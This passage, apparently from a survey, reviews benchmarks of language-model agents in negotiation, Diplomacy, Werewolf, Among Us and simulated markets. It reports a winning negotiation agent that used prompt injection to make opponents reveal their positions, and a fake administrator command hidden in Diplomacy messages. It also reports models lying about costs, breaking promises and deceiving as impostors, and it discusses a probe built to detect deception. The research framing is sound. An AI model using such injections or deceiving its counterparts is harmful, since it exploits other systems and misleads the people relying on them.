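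These models are all obsolete, so their scores say little about current ones. However, the change in their ranking from one design to another still shows what each design measures. The table covers games with a single issue on which the agents' interests conflict. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Deals with a copy | Score with a copy | Deals with rivals | Score with rivals | Score per deal with rivals |
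|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 88% | 0.44 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 0.38 | 59% | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 0.26 | 57% | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Chat-bison (Google) | 35% | 0.18 | 49% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Command (Cohere) | 10% | 0.05 | 52% | 0.23 | 0.45 |

When a model bargained with a copy of itself, every deal scored exactly 0.5, so its self-play score is half its deal rate. Claude 2 led in self-play because its copies reached deals most often. Against other models, GPT-3.5 moved from third place to first, mainly because it scored higher per deal. Its overall lead over Claude 2 is only about one standard error, so the order of those two is uncertain. Its advantage over GPT-4 in score per deal is larger, at nearly three standard errors.

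Self-play is more informative when the agents can create value. In some games, Davidson and colleagues gave both agents the same preference without telling them so. Copies of GPT-4 reached a deal in only 58% of these games, but those deals scored 0.99, almost the maximum. Copies of Claude 2 agreed in 75% of games but scored 0.61 per deal, so they often compromised even though they wanted the same thing. When the two sides valued two issues differently, most models' deals scored between 0.52 and 0.56, barely above the 0.5 available without any trade-off.

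Later models do much better, though on a different exercise. In *PieArena*, 23 pairs of business students negotiated a job offer with several terms and achieved 87.4% of the largest possible total. Copies of GPT-5 negotiating with each other achieved 96.0%, compared with 80.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 75.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A harness that tracked the other side's likely preferences and set goals for each round raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 86.0%, but GPT-5 gained only one point. With the harness, no model scored significantly below the students.

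For cross-play, the same organisers rank models by their share of the total. This measures claiming well, but it can reward a model for winning a large part of a small total. A negotiator who takes 60% of a total of 8 gets 4.8, while one who takes half of 12 gets 6. Someone choosing an agent to negotiate for them would want the second, so the share ranking should be reported with the efficiency figures.

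### Seats and first offers

A model's result also depends on which side it plays. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform with three bargaining games, and reported 60 negotiations for every ordered pair of four models. In a game of exchanging resources, GPT-4 won 76% of the decisive games against Claude 2.1 when GPT-4 moved second, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when it moved second. An organiser who had tested only one order would have mistaken the advantage of moving second for skill.

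In this game, GPT-4 won more often than Claude 2.1 as the second player but gained less on average, 1.38 units to Claude 2.1's 2.45. GPT-4 often traded ten units of a plentiful resource for three of a scarce one, apparently to diversify, although its goal was to maximise its total.

The platform's price game used the numbers from the example above, a cost of 40 and a value of 60. The seller named the first price, and most pairs settled below the midpoint of 50. GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying 41 on average, which gave it 19 of the 20 units of surplus. The four models got similar prices as sellers but differed more as buyers, so a test of sellers alone would have missed the largest difference between them.

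Playing both seats equally often removes the bias from a simple average. *PieArena* also estimates it, with a formula close to Elo's. The model predicts the first party's share as

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), where η = θ₁ − θ₂ + f + r.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' skills, f is the effect of speaking first, and r is the advantage of that role in that scenario. If the skills are equal and f and r add up to 0.4, the first party should get 60% of the total, so a 60% share in that position does not show that a model is more skilled. For the same purpose, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) has each of five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, buy from and sell to every model, itself included, which gives 25 pairings.

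The order of play does not always matter. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studies supply-chain contracts between buyers and sellers, the models' results were nearly the same whichever side opened. The models took about three rounds on average to agree, while theory predicts that rational parties would need at most two.

Part of a seat's advantage may come from the first offer. When people bargain, the opening number tends to pull the final price towards it, an effect called anchoring. Bianchi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the seller's first price and the final price in 100 games between copies of GPT-4. However, they drew the seller's cost at random for each game. A seller with a higher cost has reason to open higher and hold out for more, which would produce a correlation even without anchoring. A cleaner test would keep the cost fixed and assign the opening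 price at random.

GPT-4 tended to answer with a price halfway between the last two offers, which may explain how anchoring works. If a buyer has offered 40, a seller who opened at 60 can expect to settle near 50, and one who opened at 70 near 55. An agent with this habit rewards extreme openings, whatever the item is worth. The habit also leads to mistakes. When the buyer's valuation was about ten times the seller's cost, GPT-4, as the buyer, answered the seller's opening price with a higher one in 41% of games, compared with 11% under ordinary valuations. Telling it to be self-interested made no significant difference.

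### Feigned need, warmth and dominance

The wording of an agent's instructions can change its results even when the model stays the same. Bianchi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as both players, giving only the second player a persona. In one version they instructed it to fake desperation and beg, and in another to be cunning and insult its opponent. Each version played 80 games. Pretending to be desperate raised payoffs by up to 20%.

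The cunning persona shows why a win rate alone can mislead. In one game, the first player holds $100 and the two negotiate a split, but both get nothing if they fail to agree. The ordinary second player never got more than half. The cunning one got more than half in 82% of decisive games, yet its average payoff was about $49, almost the same as the ordinary player's. Its insults won it a larger share in some games but destroyed the deal in others, and a win rate that counts only decisive games leaves out those failed deals.

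Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied prompts on a much larger scale by recruiting 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the competition resembled self-play in which only the prompts differed. Each agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and the terms of a job, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. The organisers scored the value an agent claimed, the value the pair created, the number of turns the pair took and how the other agent rated the experience. From trial data, they estimated that repeating the competition with 100 to 200 negotiations per agent would usually produce the same winner.

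GPT-4.5 then rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on self-interest. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations they also earned more points overall, but fewer per deal. Agents with dominant prompts earned more per deal, but their deals created less value.

Both findings about warmth can hold if warm agents earn less per deal but close more deals. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations with an average surplus of 9, and a cold one closes 60% with an average of 12. Counting failed negotiations as zero, the warm agent averages 8.1 per negotiation and the cold one 7.2. The average per deal may also overstate how well the cold agent bargains, because if it fails to close deals with the most resistant opponents, its remaining deals come from easier ones.

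These correlations come from prompts that participants wrote themselves, so they do not show that adding friendly words to a given prompt would help. A participant who asked for a friendly tone may also have given better advice about priorities or walking away. In experiments that assign a personality directly, friendlier agents often do worse. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), sellers with a competitive persona won 65% of their games at an average price of 55.96, while altruistic sellers won 15% at 43.63. In the simulated hiring talks of *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), agreeableness reduced both the number of deals and the points earned, while extraversion increased both.

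One likely reason for the conflict is that warmth differs from agreeableness. Vaccaro and colleagues' participants were trying to win, and a prompt can ask for both a kind tone and a firm price limit. An agent told to be altruistic or agreeable is being told to make concessions. The effects of personality also depend on the game. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) cites research on people in which agreeableness was a handicap when dividing a fixed total but not when trading across several issues, and anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives.

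Personas in language models do not necessarily behave like personalities in people. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compared simulated disputes between buyers and sellers with human ones. Higher agreeableness lowered the models' scores, and GPT-4's fell whether it played the buyer or the seller, but no personality trait predicted the human participants' scores. The models may follow an assigned trait more consistently than a person with that trait would.

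Models also mislead each other without being prompted to. In *PieArena*, a language model checked the transcripts for lies. The lie rate of o4-mini-high was 6.4% in negotiations over several terms and 46.8% in those over price alone, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 23.3% to 50.4%. *PieArena* suggests that arguments about price rest on claims the other side can't check, such as costs, urgency and rival offers. Models that lied more than their opponent tended to get a slightly larger share, by about 1.9 percentage points for a difference of one standard deviation. But Grok 4 negotiated competitively with a lie rate of about 11%, so lying more than the opponent wasn't necessary for success. Negotiations like these end with a single deal, so a liar never meets the same opponent again, whereas Diplomacy players have to keep dealing with the players they deceive.

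### Accepted losses and misstated payoffs

Some poor results come from misunderstanding the game. Bianchi and colleagues found that in about 20% of GPT-3.5's price games, the model misread a goal that mentioned its production cost of 40 and tried to sell for exactly 40, which would leave it no surplus. In another game, GPT-3.5 offered Claude 2.1 $30 in return for $10. Claude 2.1 accepted the trade as fair, although it had no money to give.

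Such errors can also hurt the stronger model. In one game, GPT-4 offered an even split and GPT-3.5 replied with an impossible proposal. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice, but it changed its own offer in the process and gave away most of the money. A capable negotiator should profit from a confused opponent, so matches between unequal models partly measure how well the stronger one handles its opponent's errors.

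GPT-4 also had trouble applying a rule it seemed to know. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. GPT-4 accepted nearly every offer above zero, which is the rational choice, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned the game by name. The researchers then added a turn, which switched the players' roles but left the last player with the same choice. GPT-4 was now more likely to reject an offer the less fair it was. As with the chess openings, good play in a famous position was weak evidence that the model could work out the answer.

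Newer models seldom accept a deal worse than walking away. In *PieArena*, rates of compliance with the walk-away value ranged from 95.0% for ERNIE-4.5 to 100%, with most models above 99%. The sample was favourable because the organisers had already excluded models that failed to walk away when no good deal existed. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues tested each of 13 models in 600 negotiations where no good deal existed. Twelve models never agreed to a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so about once. Across all its negotiations, however, Qwen3.6-Plus broke a hard rule, such as the limit on its own price, about 2% of the time.

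Avoiding losses becomes harder when the agent has to work out its own limit. In a version of TERMS-Bench with resale values, delivery costs and overheads, GPT-4o-mini lost money on about a third of the deals it closed. It also walked away from 66% of negotiations, so eagerness to agree does not fully explain its losses.

Models have abruptly become better at calculating the value of a finished deal. In PieArena, GPT-4.1 stated its own payoff correctly only 5.4% of the time and Grok 3 15.3%, compared with 99.6% for GPT-5 and 100% for GPT-5.2. Grok 3 still finished in the middle of the table, so a model can bargain tolerably with only a rough sense of which terms it prefers. But it would be risky to employ as an agent, because it would misreport the deal's value to its principal. The harness that improved joint gains made this problem worse for some models. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy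 in negotiations over several terms fell from 80.0% to 56.8%, possibly because the extra notes and plans gave it more text to keep track of.

Other failures have little to do with bargaining. Only 68.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's final outputs in PieArena followed the required format, often because it added an explanation to an otherwise correct answer. A change to the harness could fix this. In the older study by Davidson and colleagues, agents sometimes made offers that contradicted the limits in their own private notes. GPT-4's offers were consistent with its notes 91% of the time, and Claude 2's were 79% of the time. These contradictions are failures of execution that could cost an agent money.

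### Skill, prompt or compliant opponent

A high negotiation score can reflect the model's skill, the instructions it received or the weakness of the other side, and these are hard to separate. In NegotiationArena, GPT-4 bought at 41, which could mean that it was an excellent buyer or that the sellers, one of which sometimes aimed for exactly 40, bargained weakly.

Zhang and colleagues try to remove this ambiguity by replacing the opponent with a program. Each of their 13 models played the same 1,800 price negotiations against it, with the same prompt and a limit of ten rounds per negotiation. The program has a hidden reservation price, urgency and attitude, and follows fixed rules for making and accepting offers. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but cannot change them. Differences in the tested models' results therefore can't come from differences between their opponents.

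The scores still varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69.4% of the available surplus, GPT-5.5 60.6% and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro 52.2%. All three reached a deal in more than 99% of the negotiations where one was possible. GPT-4o-mini captured 18.9%, less than half as much as a simple rule that gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. The ranking changed little when historical Amazon prices for 831 products replaced the invented ones. The rank correlation was 0.90 across the 11 models tested both ways.

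These results are good evidence of stable differences in skill, at least against this opponent. But the program exploits agents who concede quickly and gives way to those who hold firm, so it favours firm bargaining. Real counterparts may take offence at the same firmness and leave. The better models seem to have won mainly by managing their own offers well, with little help from reading the other side. Every model captured less surplus when the program's messages contained honest clues to its attitude, although the gap was small for some. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much, and pressure made their play more brittle. Their estimates of the program's hidden limits and attitude also did not improve over the ten rounds.

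Vaccaro and colleagues' competition is the strongest evidence that prompts influence results, because every entrant used the same model. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their positions. It then asked how it was supposed to accept anything worse than what they had revealed. Its success depended on a security flaw in GPT-4o-mini, and opponents' ratings of their experience with it put it in the bottom 4%. The best all-round agent had a more ordinary prompt, which told it to analyse its role, priorities, price limits, counterpart and possible strategies before negotiating, and to keep that analysis private. It reached deals in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for claiming value and the 99th for creating it.

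Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found that agents using a stronger model got better prices. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then haggled over their real belongings in an office marketplace. Two of the four runs randomly assigned each participant an agent using either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer bought a broken bicycle for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did.

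Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect in that market. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that difference came from the asking prices they had named in their interviews, which were about $26 higher. Participants did not notice the better model's advantage. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus and Haiku agents almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that an agent has negotiated well.

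The two studies' findings can be reconciled by looking at what the prompts contained. Most of the instructions that Anthropic tested concerned manner, such as being friendly or driving a hard bargain, while the best prompt in the competition gave a weak model a method of preparation. PieArena's harness supplied something similar, which helped the weaker models a good deal but GPT-5 hardly at all. Stronger models may already do much of this preparation unprompted. If so, prompts should explain less of the difference in results between current models than they did between copies of GPT-4o-mini, though a prompt that reveals the agent's limit or tells it to be generous could still ruin a strong model's results.

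Even in Project Deal, a seller's gains may come from facing a weak opponent. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average price of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise concludes that trading between agents becomes lopsided when one side has the better model. The seller does earn more money in such trades, but the gain would shrink as buyers switched to better agents.

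Trained people are a harder test because they do not share a model's habits. In PieArena, GPT-5 bargained over the price of a property with business students who had just finished a negotiation course, and it took 60.3% of the surplus across a balanced set of 68 sessions. Adding a harness made no significant difference to its share, which suggests the advantage came from the model. GPT-5 also used the harness in 40 sessions over the terms of a job, after the students had been coached for that kind of negotiation. It took 46.2%, which is too close to half to show that either side was better.

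## Diplomacy and hidden-role games

Researchers use Diplomacy and hidden-role games to measure persuasion and deception. In the board game Diplomacy, players can break their agreements, whereas a price negotiation ends in a binding one. Hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Among Us secretly give some players roles in which they can hardly win without misleading the others.

### The rules of Diplomacy

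In Diplomacy, seven players each control one European power. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds more of them can build more armies and fleets. The first to hold 18 wins. On each turn the players exchange messages, in private or with the whole table, and then write orders for all their units without seeing anyone else's. The referee carries out all the orders at once, with no element of chance.

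In *Diplomacy*, a unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit, or help carry an army across water. All units are equally strong and only one can occupy a province, so driving out a defender takes an attacker and at least one supporting unit, which may belong to another power. The game's designer meant players to need each other, and according to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), no player can win without help. However, a player who has promised support can still order something else.

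### From a promise to an order

Because every turn ends in written orders, researchers can compare what players said with what they did. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak, the strait north of Denmark, and plans to move it to the North Sea. England suggests moving to Sweden instead, from where Germany could later take St Petersburg from Russia. England offers to support the move with its fleet in Norway, and Germany agrees.

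If Germany then orders its fleet to Sweden, it has kept its promise, and England has persuaded it to change its plan. If Germany attacks Norway instead, it has broken its promise. To tell these cases apart, the researchers ask players for their intended orders before the talks begin. Let m be the move a player promised or heard suggested, I the orders that player first intended, and F the orders the player finally gave. Then

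broken commitment: m is not in F;

persuasion: m is in F but was not in I.

Neither definition captures intent. If Germany agrees in good faith, then moves to Denmark to stop a French attack and forgets to tell England, the first definition still counts this as a broken commitment. The method also misses lies that mention no particular move, such as a false offer of alliance. The program that extracts promised moves from ordinary English also makes mistakes. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It did better on persuasion, where 81% of the cases it flagged were real and it found 72% of the real ones.

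### Cicero

Meta's Cicero combined a fairly small language model with a separate planning system. In an online league it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. That result did not show whether Cicero succeeded because of its messages or its planning.

Wongkamjan and colleagues found that planning mattered far more than communication to Cicero's results. They ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. Copies that exchanged messages about moves finished with only 0.2 more supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9) than copies that sent random messages from old games. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

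The researchers also ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that some opponents were programs. Cicero won 20. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally skilled. Its average supply centre count was also higher than the human players' for each of the seven powers.

Cicero was less persuasive than people. Human players followed 21.1% of the suggestions that other humans made and 10.9% of Cicero's. But Cicero seemed more reliable. The program flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Yet people suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from humans. Their suspicions were little better than chance. Players caught five of the 45 lies they told each other, and marking the same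 number of messages at random would have caught about three.

The comparison may understate how persuasive Cicero is. By the end of a game most players could tell which opponents were programs, and they told Cicero 273 lies, so they may have discounted its advice because it came from a program. The difference in broken commitments is also uncertain, since half of the flagged cases were false alarms and the detection program may misclassify people's looser writing more often than Cicero's.

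### Conventions formed in self-play

Cicero learned from records of human games, but DORA, an earlier agent from the same company, learned Diplomacy without human data by playing only against itself. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was trained on a version of the game without messages. In a two-player variant that pits France against Austria, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games. With seven players, its success depended on who the other players were.

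The table shows the score of one agent playing against six copies of another, so an equal share would be 14.3%. SearchBot is an older program that learned from human games. The "human-start agent" also began with human games, then improved through self-play.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
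| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA plays badly even among copies of an agent trained the same way from a different random seed. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each training run settles on its own conventions, which work only among players who share them.

Support orders show how this can happen. Suppose two allied armies want to take a province that one enemy unit defends. Either can move in while the other supports it, and both plans work equally well. The attack fails if each army supports the other, because neither moves, or if both move in, because they block each other. Copies that train together settle on one plan and have no reason to learn the other. If ten such choices mattered and each training run settled them at random, two runs would agree on all ten only one time in 1,024.

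Two-player zero-sum games avoid this problem because there is no ally to coordinate with. A Nash equilibrium strategy there guarantees a player at least its equilibrium result, whatever the opponent does. With seven players, there is no such guarantee if the other six follow a different equilibrium. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) pursues one remedy, which is to penalise an agent during training for deviating too far from human play.

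A high joint score between copies may therefore depend on habits that no other player shares. The games between copies of Cicero are also weaker evidence, because copies can predict one another well without talking, and messages might matter more among different players. Language models probably have some protection against private conventions, because they all learn from overlapping human text and can write which army will move.

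### General-purpose models in Diplomacy

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. The harness describes each unit's surroundings in text, including the nearest enemies and centres to capture. Each model keeps a private diary and rates every other power on a scale from enemy to ally. If a model repeatedly fails to give a valid order for a unit, that unit holds.

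The tested model always played France, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Each model played 20 games, which ended by 1925, with three rounds of messages before each set of orders. The score is

last year survived + supply centres + years left at the time of a win.

With years counted from 1900, France scores 25 + 10 = 35 if it survives to 1925 with 10 centres, and 25 + 18 + 5 = 48 if it wins in 1920 with 18 centres.

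OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 41.2 ± 3.1, followed by Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 40.6 ± 3.7. Gemma 3 12B scored lowest of the twelve models in the results table, with 29.4 ± 1.0. The margins of the top six overlap. Scores had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, so those ratings account for less than half of the variation in scores. Every model faced the same weak opponent, which makes the scores comparable, but the scores may not predict how the models would do against each other.

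Instructions also made a large difference. Under the basic prompt, many models wasted turns by ordering their units to hold. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt with firm instructions to attack, Devstral-Small's wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine in ten. A low score under the basic prompt can therefore reflect caution that a few sentences of instruction would correct.

Duffy and colleagues also asked whether friendly relations slow a player's progress, because a player may hesitate to attack its allies. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by a statistically significant 3.1 points without messages and by an insignificant 0.65 points with them. But the reported p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 and 2.4 points, so the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance, and the experiment doesn't settle the question.

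### Broken promises and failed orders

Duffy and colleagues measured reliability by having four models play France in eight games each. GPT-4o identified the promises each model made and judged whether the model kept them in its next set of orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. These rates are not comparable with Cicero's 0.76% because that figure is a share of all messages, most of which contain no promises.

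The models broke between 10% and 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but between 66% and 76% of their promises of support. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand which promises would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that a model can stay neutral by doing nothing, while support requires an exactly worded order. The harness listed possible supports for a model's own units, but the model had to work out how to support another power's units. The game engine also rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders. Many apparent betrayals could therefore be mistakes in carrying out a promise.

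The private diaries make it possible to separate deception from mistakes. After each round of talks, the harness prompts the model to state which agreed moves it intends to carry out. A broken promise is deception if the diary shows that the model planned to break it, and a mistake if the model planned to keep it but submitted an invalid order. A count that combined messages, diaries and orders would measure deception much better than the published rates do.

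One game shows both the value of the diary and a limit of checking only the next orders. In autumn 1906 Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy to pull back two armies or face war. In return it offered peace and said it would move an army to Tuscany. Italy complied. In spring 1908 Kimi-K2 used the army in Tuscany to invade Rome, and wrote in its diary that the army was well placed to threaten Italy. The automatic check would probably have counted the promise as kept, because the invasion came more than a year later. But the diary entry shows only that Kimi-K2 took an opportunity in 1908, not that its offer was false when it was made.

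Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion separately by replaying a single moment of the game many times. Every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to improve relations using a prescribed method. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, while a fake administrator's command hidden in a message succeeded 31%. Like the prompt injection that won the negotiation competition, the fake command exploited a security weakness rather than the other side's judgement. All six targets were copies of Mistral-Small, so other models may be harder or easier to sway.

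### Werewolf and the order of speaking

In the usual eight-player version of Werewolf, two werewolves know each other and secretly kill a villager each night. A seer learns one player's role each night, a doctor protects one player, and the other four villagers have no special power. By day everyone debates and votes on whom to expel. The villagers win by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as villagers.

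In *Werewolf Arena*, Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) simulated 100,000 games to show how much the outcome depends on talk. Villagers won 1.2% of games when they shared no information and all of them when the seer named every werewolf it found and everyone believed it. In actual play, seers take a risk when they speak, because the werewolves may kill them that night or claim to be the true seer.

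Players in hidden-role games have to decide when to speak as well as what to say. In Werewolf Arena, each player bids for every turn, from 0 (prefers to listen) to 4 (must answer a direct remark). The highest bidder speaks, and ties favour players the last speaker mentioned. In one game, when the seer exposed one of the werewolves, both werewolves bid 4 to defend her and the villagers bid 0 or 2. *WOLF* (2025) widens the scale to 10 and reduces the later influence of players who bid high too often. Kaggle's Game Arena instead gives every player up to two turns a day and rotates who starts. The fixed order prevents talkative models from dominating the debate, but it also means the game doesn't test when models choose to speak.

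Bailis and colleagues measured the effect of each remark by asking all the players after it how they would vote, and kept the answers out of the players' memories. Like the intended orders in Diplomacy, these trial votes show whether a remark changed a decision. In the final between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4's werewolves spoke 3.1 times a round and Gemini's 1.8, and Gemini's villagers sometimes treated GPT-4's long, formal speeches as suspicious. Gemini was the stronger player overall, but the match had only ten games. Even eight wins out of ten would leave a 95% interval for the win rate of about 44% to 97%.

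Game Arena's February 2026 results are based on 31,472 games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compare models in the same role, because a plain win rate would favor a model that drew the easier side. Their rating gives more weight to the roles and opponents that best separate the models. The strongest model scores about zero on this scale, and the others score lower.

| Model | Rating | Elo rating |
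|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | 0 |

The Elo gap between the top and bottom models is 151 points, compared with 800 between the same two models in chess. The gap is probably smaller because each player is one of eight and often loses through a teammate's mistake. Results also varied by role in ways the overall rating does not show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did poorly as the seer, possibly because they could not share what they knew without drawing suspicion.

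More direct measures of skill at deception and detection were uninformative. Every model voted for a true opponent about 65% of the time, because players tend to vote with the group to avoid revealing what they know. The survival rate of important players was also misleading, since a team may gain from sacrificing one. The Decoder describes a tournament by the company Foaster in which a werewolf gave up its own partner to look trustworthy, a clever deception that a survival measure would penalise.

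### Separate scores for deceiving and detecting

Among Us is a video game in which impostors hide among the crew of a spaceship. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) turned it into a text game with five crewmates and two impostors. Crewmates complete tasks around the ship while impostors kill them and pretend to work. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players hold three rounds of discussion and vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting both impostors. The impostors win by killing enough of the crew or surviving for 50 steps.

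Each model has two Elo ratings, one for deception, from its games as an impostor, and one for detection, from its games as a crewmate. Both start at 1500. After each game, an impostor's rating changes by

32 × (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the score that the usual Elo formula predicts against the crew's average rating. An impostor rated 1600 facing a crew that averages 1500 has an E of 0.64, so it gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a defeat.

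In 2,054 games among 18 models, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the rest, but detected impostors no better than older or smaller models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that AI progress is improving deception faster than detection. *WOLF*, which has players judge their own honesty and each other's, likewise describes models as convincing when they deceive but weak at detecting deception.

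Team size could explain part of the Among Us result. One player is half of the impostor team but only a fifth of the crew, so a strong model influences the outcome more as an impostor. Deception ratings would then spread further apart than detection ratings, and the best models would seem better at deception than detection even if they were equally good at both. A separate set of 400 games between two models supports the original conclusion, although two models are too few to establish a trend. The larger model, Llama 3.3, won more as an impostor, and the smaller one, Phi-4, won more as crew.

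The ratings also count wins regardless of how players achieve them. An impostor can win by killing efficiently when nobody is watching, and a crew can win by finishing its tasks without suspecting anyone. Mirakhor (2026) addresses this problem in AmongUs-X, a benchmark with more than 8,700 games and 21 families of models. Players report what they believe at fixed points in each meeting. If an impostor's statement makes a crewmate less suspicious of the impostor, the change in belief is evidence of deception, whoever wins the game.

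Golechha and Garriga-Alonso count as deception any statement or action that aims to mislead, including a true remark that diverts attention. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a study by Milkowski and Weninger in which models playing Among Us deceived mostly by equivocating and seldom by lying. A test that checked only for false statements would miss most of that deception.

### Lying in a game and lying outside it

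Golechha and Garriga-Alonso argue that behavior in their game is informative about deception in general. Their prompts state only the rules and the goal, whereas many other tests pressure a model to lie or assign it a dishonest persona. The models still deceive others to reach the goal, and they keep up the deception over many steps, with a memory and private notes.

They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on Phi-4's activity as it processed ready-made factual questions and answers under an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. Given one deceptive and one honest example from Among Us, the probe would score the deceptive one higher more than 95% of the time. Deception in the game therefore has something in common with deception elsewhere, though this may only be the acting, since the training instructions also asked the model to play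 a dishonest part. The probe might instead have recognised the impostor role, which largely coincided with the label "deceptive".

The opposing view is that a lie in Werewolf is a legal move, like a bluff in poker. All the players have accepted the rules, and an impostor who confesses is playing badly. The crewmates' behaviour in the same games supports this view. They almost never lied, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) had to instruct models to produce all 1,616 of the examples it needed of lying crewmates. The models lie when their role calls for it, so the games are not evidence of a general habit of lying.

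The crewmates' honesty is weaker evidence than it looks, because they have little to gain from lying. Outside games, the worrying case is one where a lie would help a model reach its goal but the user expects the truth. Neither role in Among Us reproduces this. Diplomacy comes a little closer because nobody has to lie to win, but one of Duffy and colleagues' prompts tells the model to control 18 centres and adds that "Nothing else will do", which gives it little encouragement to keep its word. The false claims about costs and rival offers in *PieArena* are closer still, although people also expect some bluffing when they haggle.

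A high deception rating in Among Us is reasonable evidence that a model can mislead other models when its goal requires it. That ability matters outside games because someone could give the model such a goal. The rating is poor evidence that the model would deceive a user who had asked for an honest answer. Researchers could test whether the rating predicts such deception by rating many models in the game and then giving them ordinary work in which a false report would hide a failure. If the models with the highest ratings also filed the most false reports, and general ability did not explain the correlation, a high rating would be a useful warning of dishonesty in ordinary work.

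## Rival businesses and simulated markets

Running a simulated shop is closer to ordinary work than playing Among Us. Nobody gives the agent a dishonest role, though it may make more money by lying to a supplier or fixing prices with a competitor. The score is an amount of money. When several agents sell in the same market, each one's profit depends on what the others charge, so the score is partly relative, even though it looks more absolute than an Elo rating.

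### A year with one vending machine

The best-known simulations of this kind come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first version, in which a single agent stocked a vending machine, set its prices and paid a daily fee. Each task was simple, but a run used more than 20 million tokens and results varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a "meltdown", a loop of irrelevant activity from which it rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to when the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, so a shortage of memory probably did not cause them.

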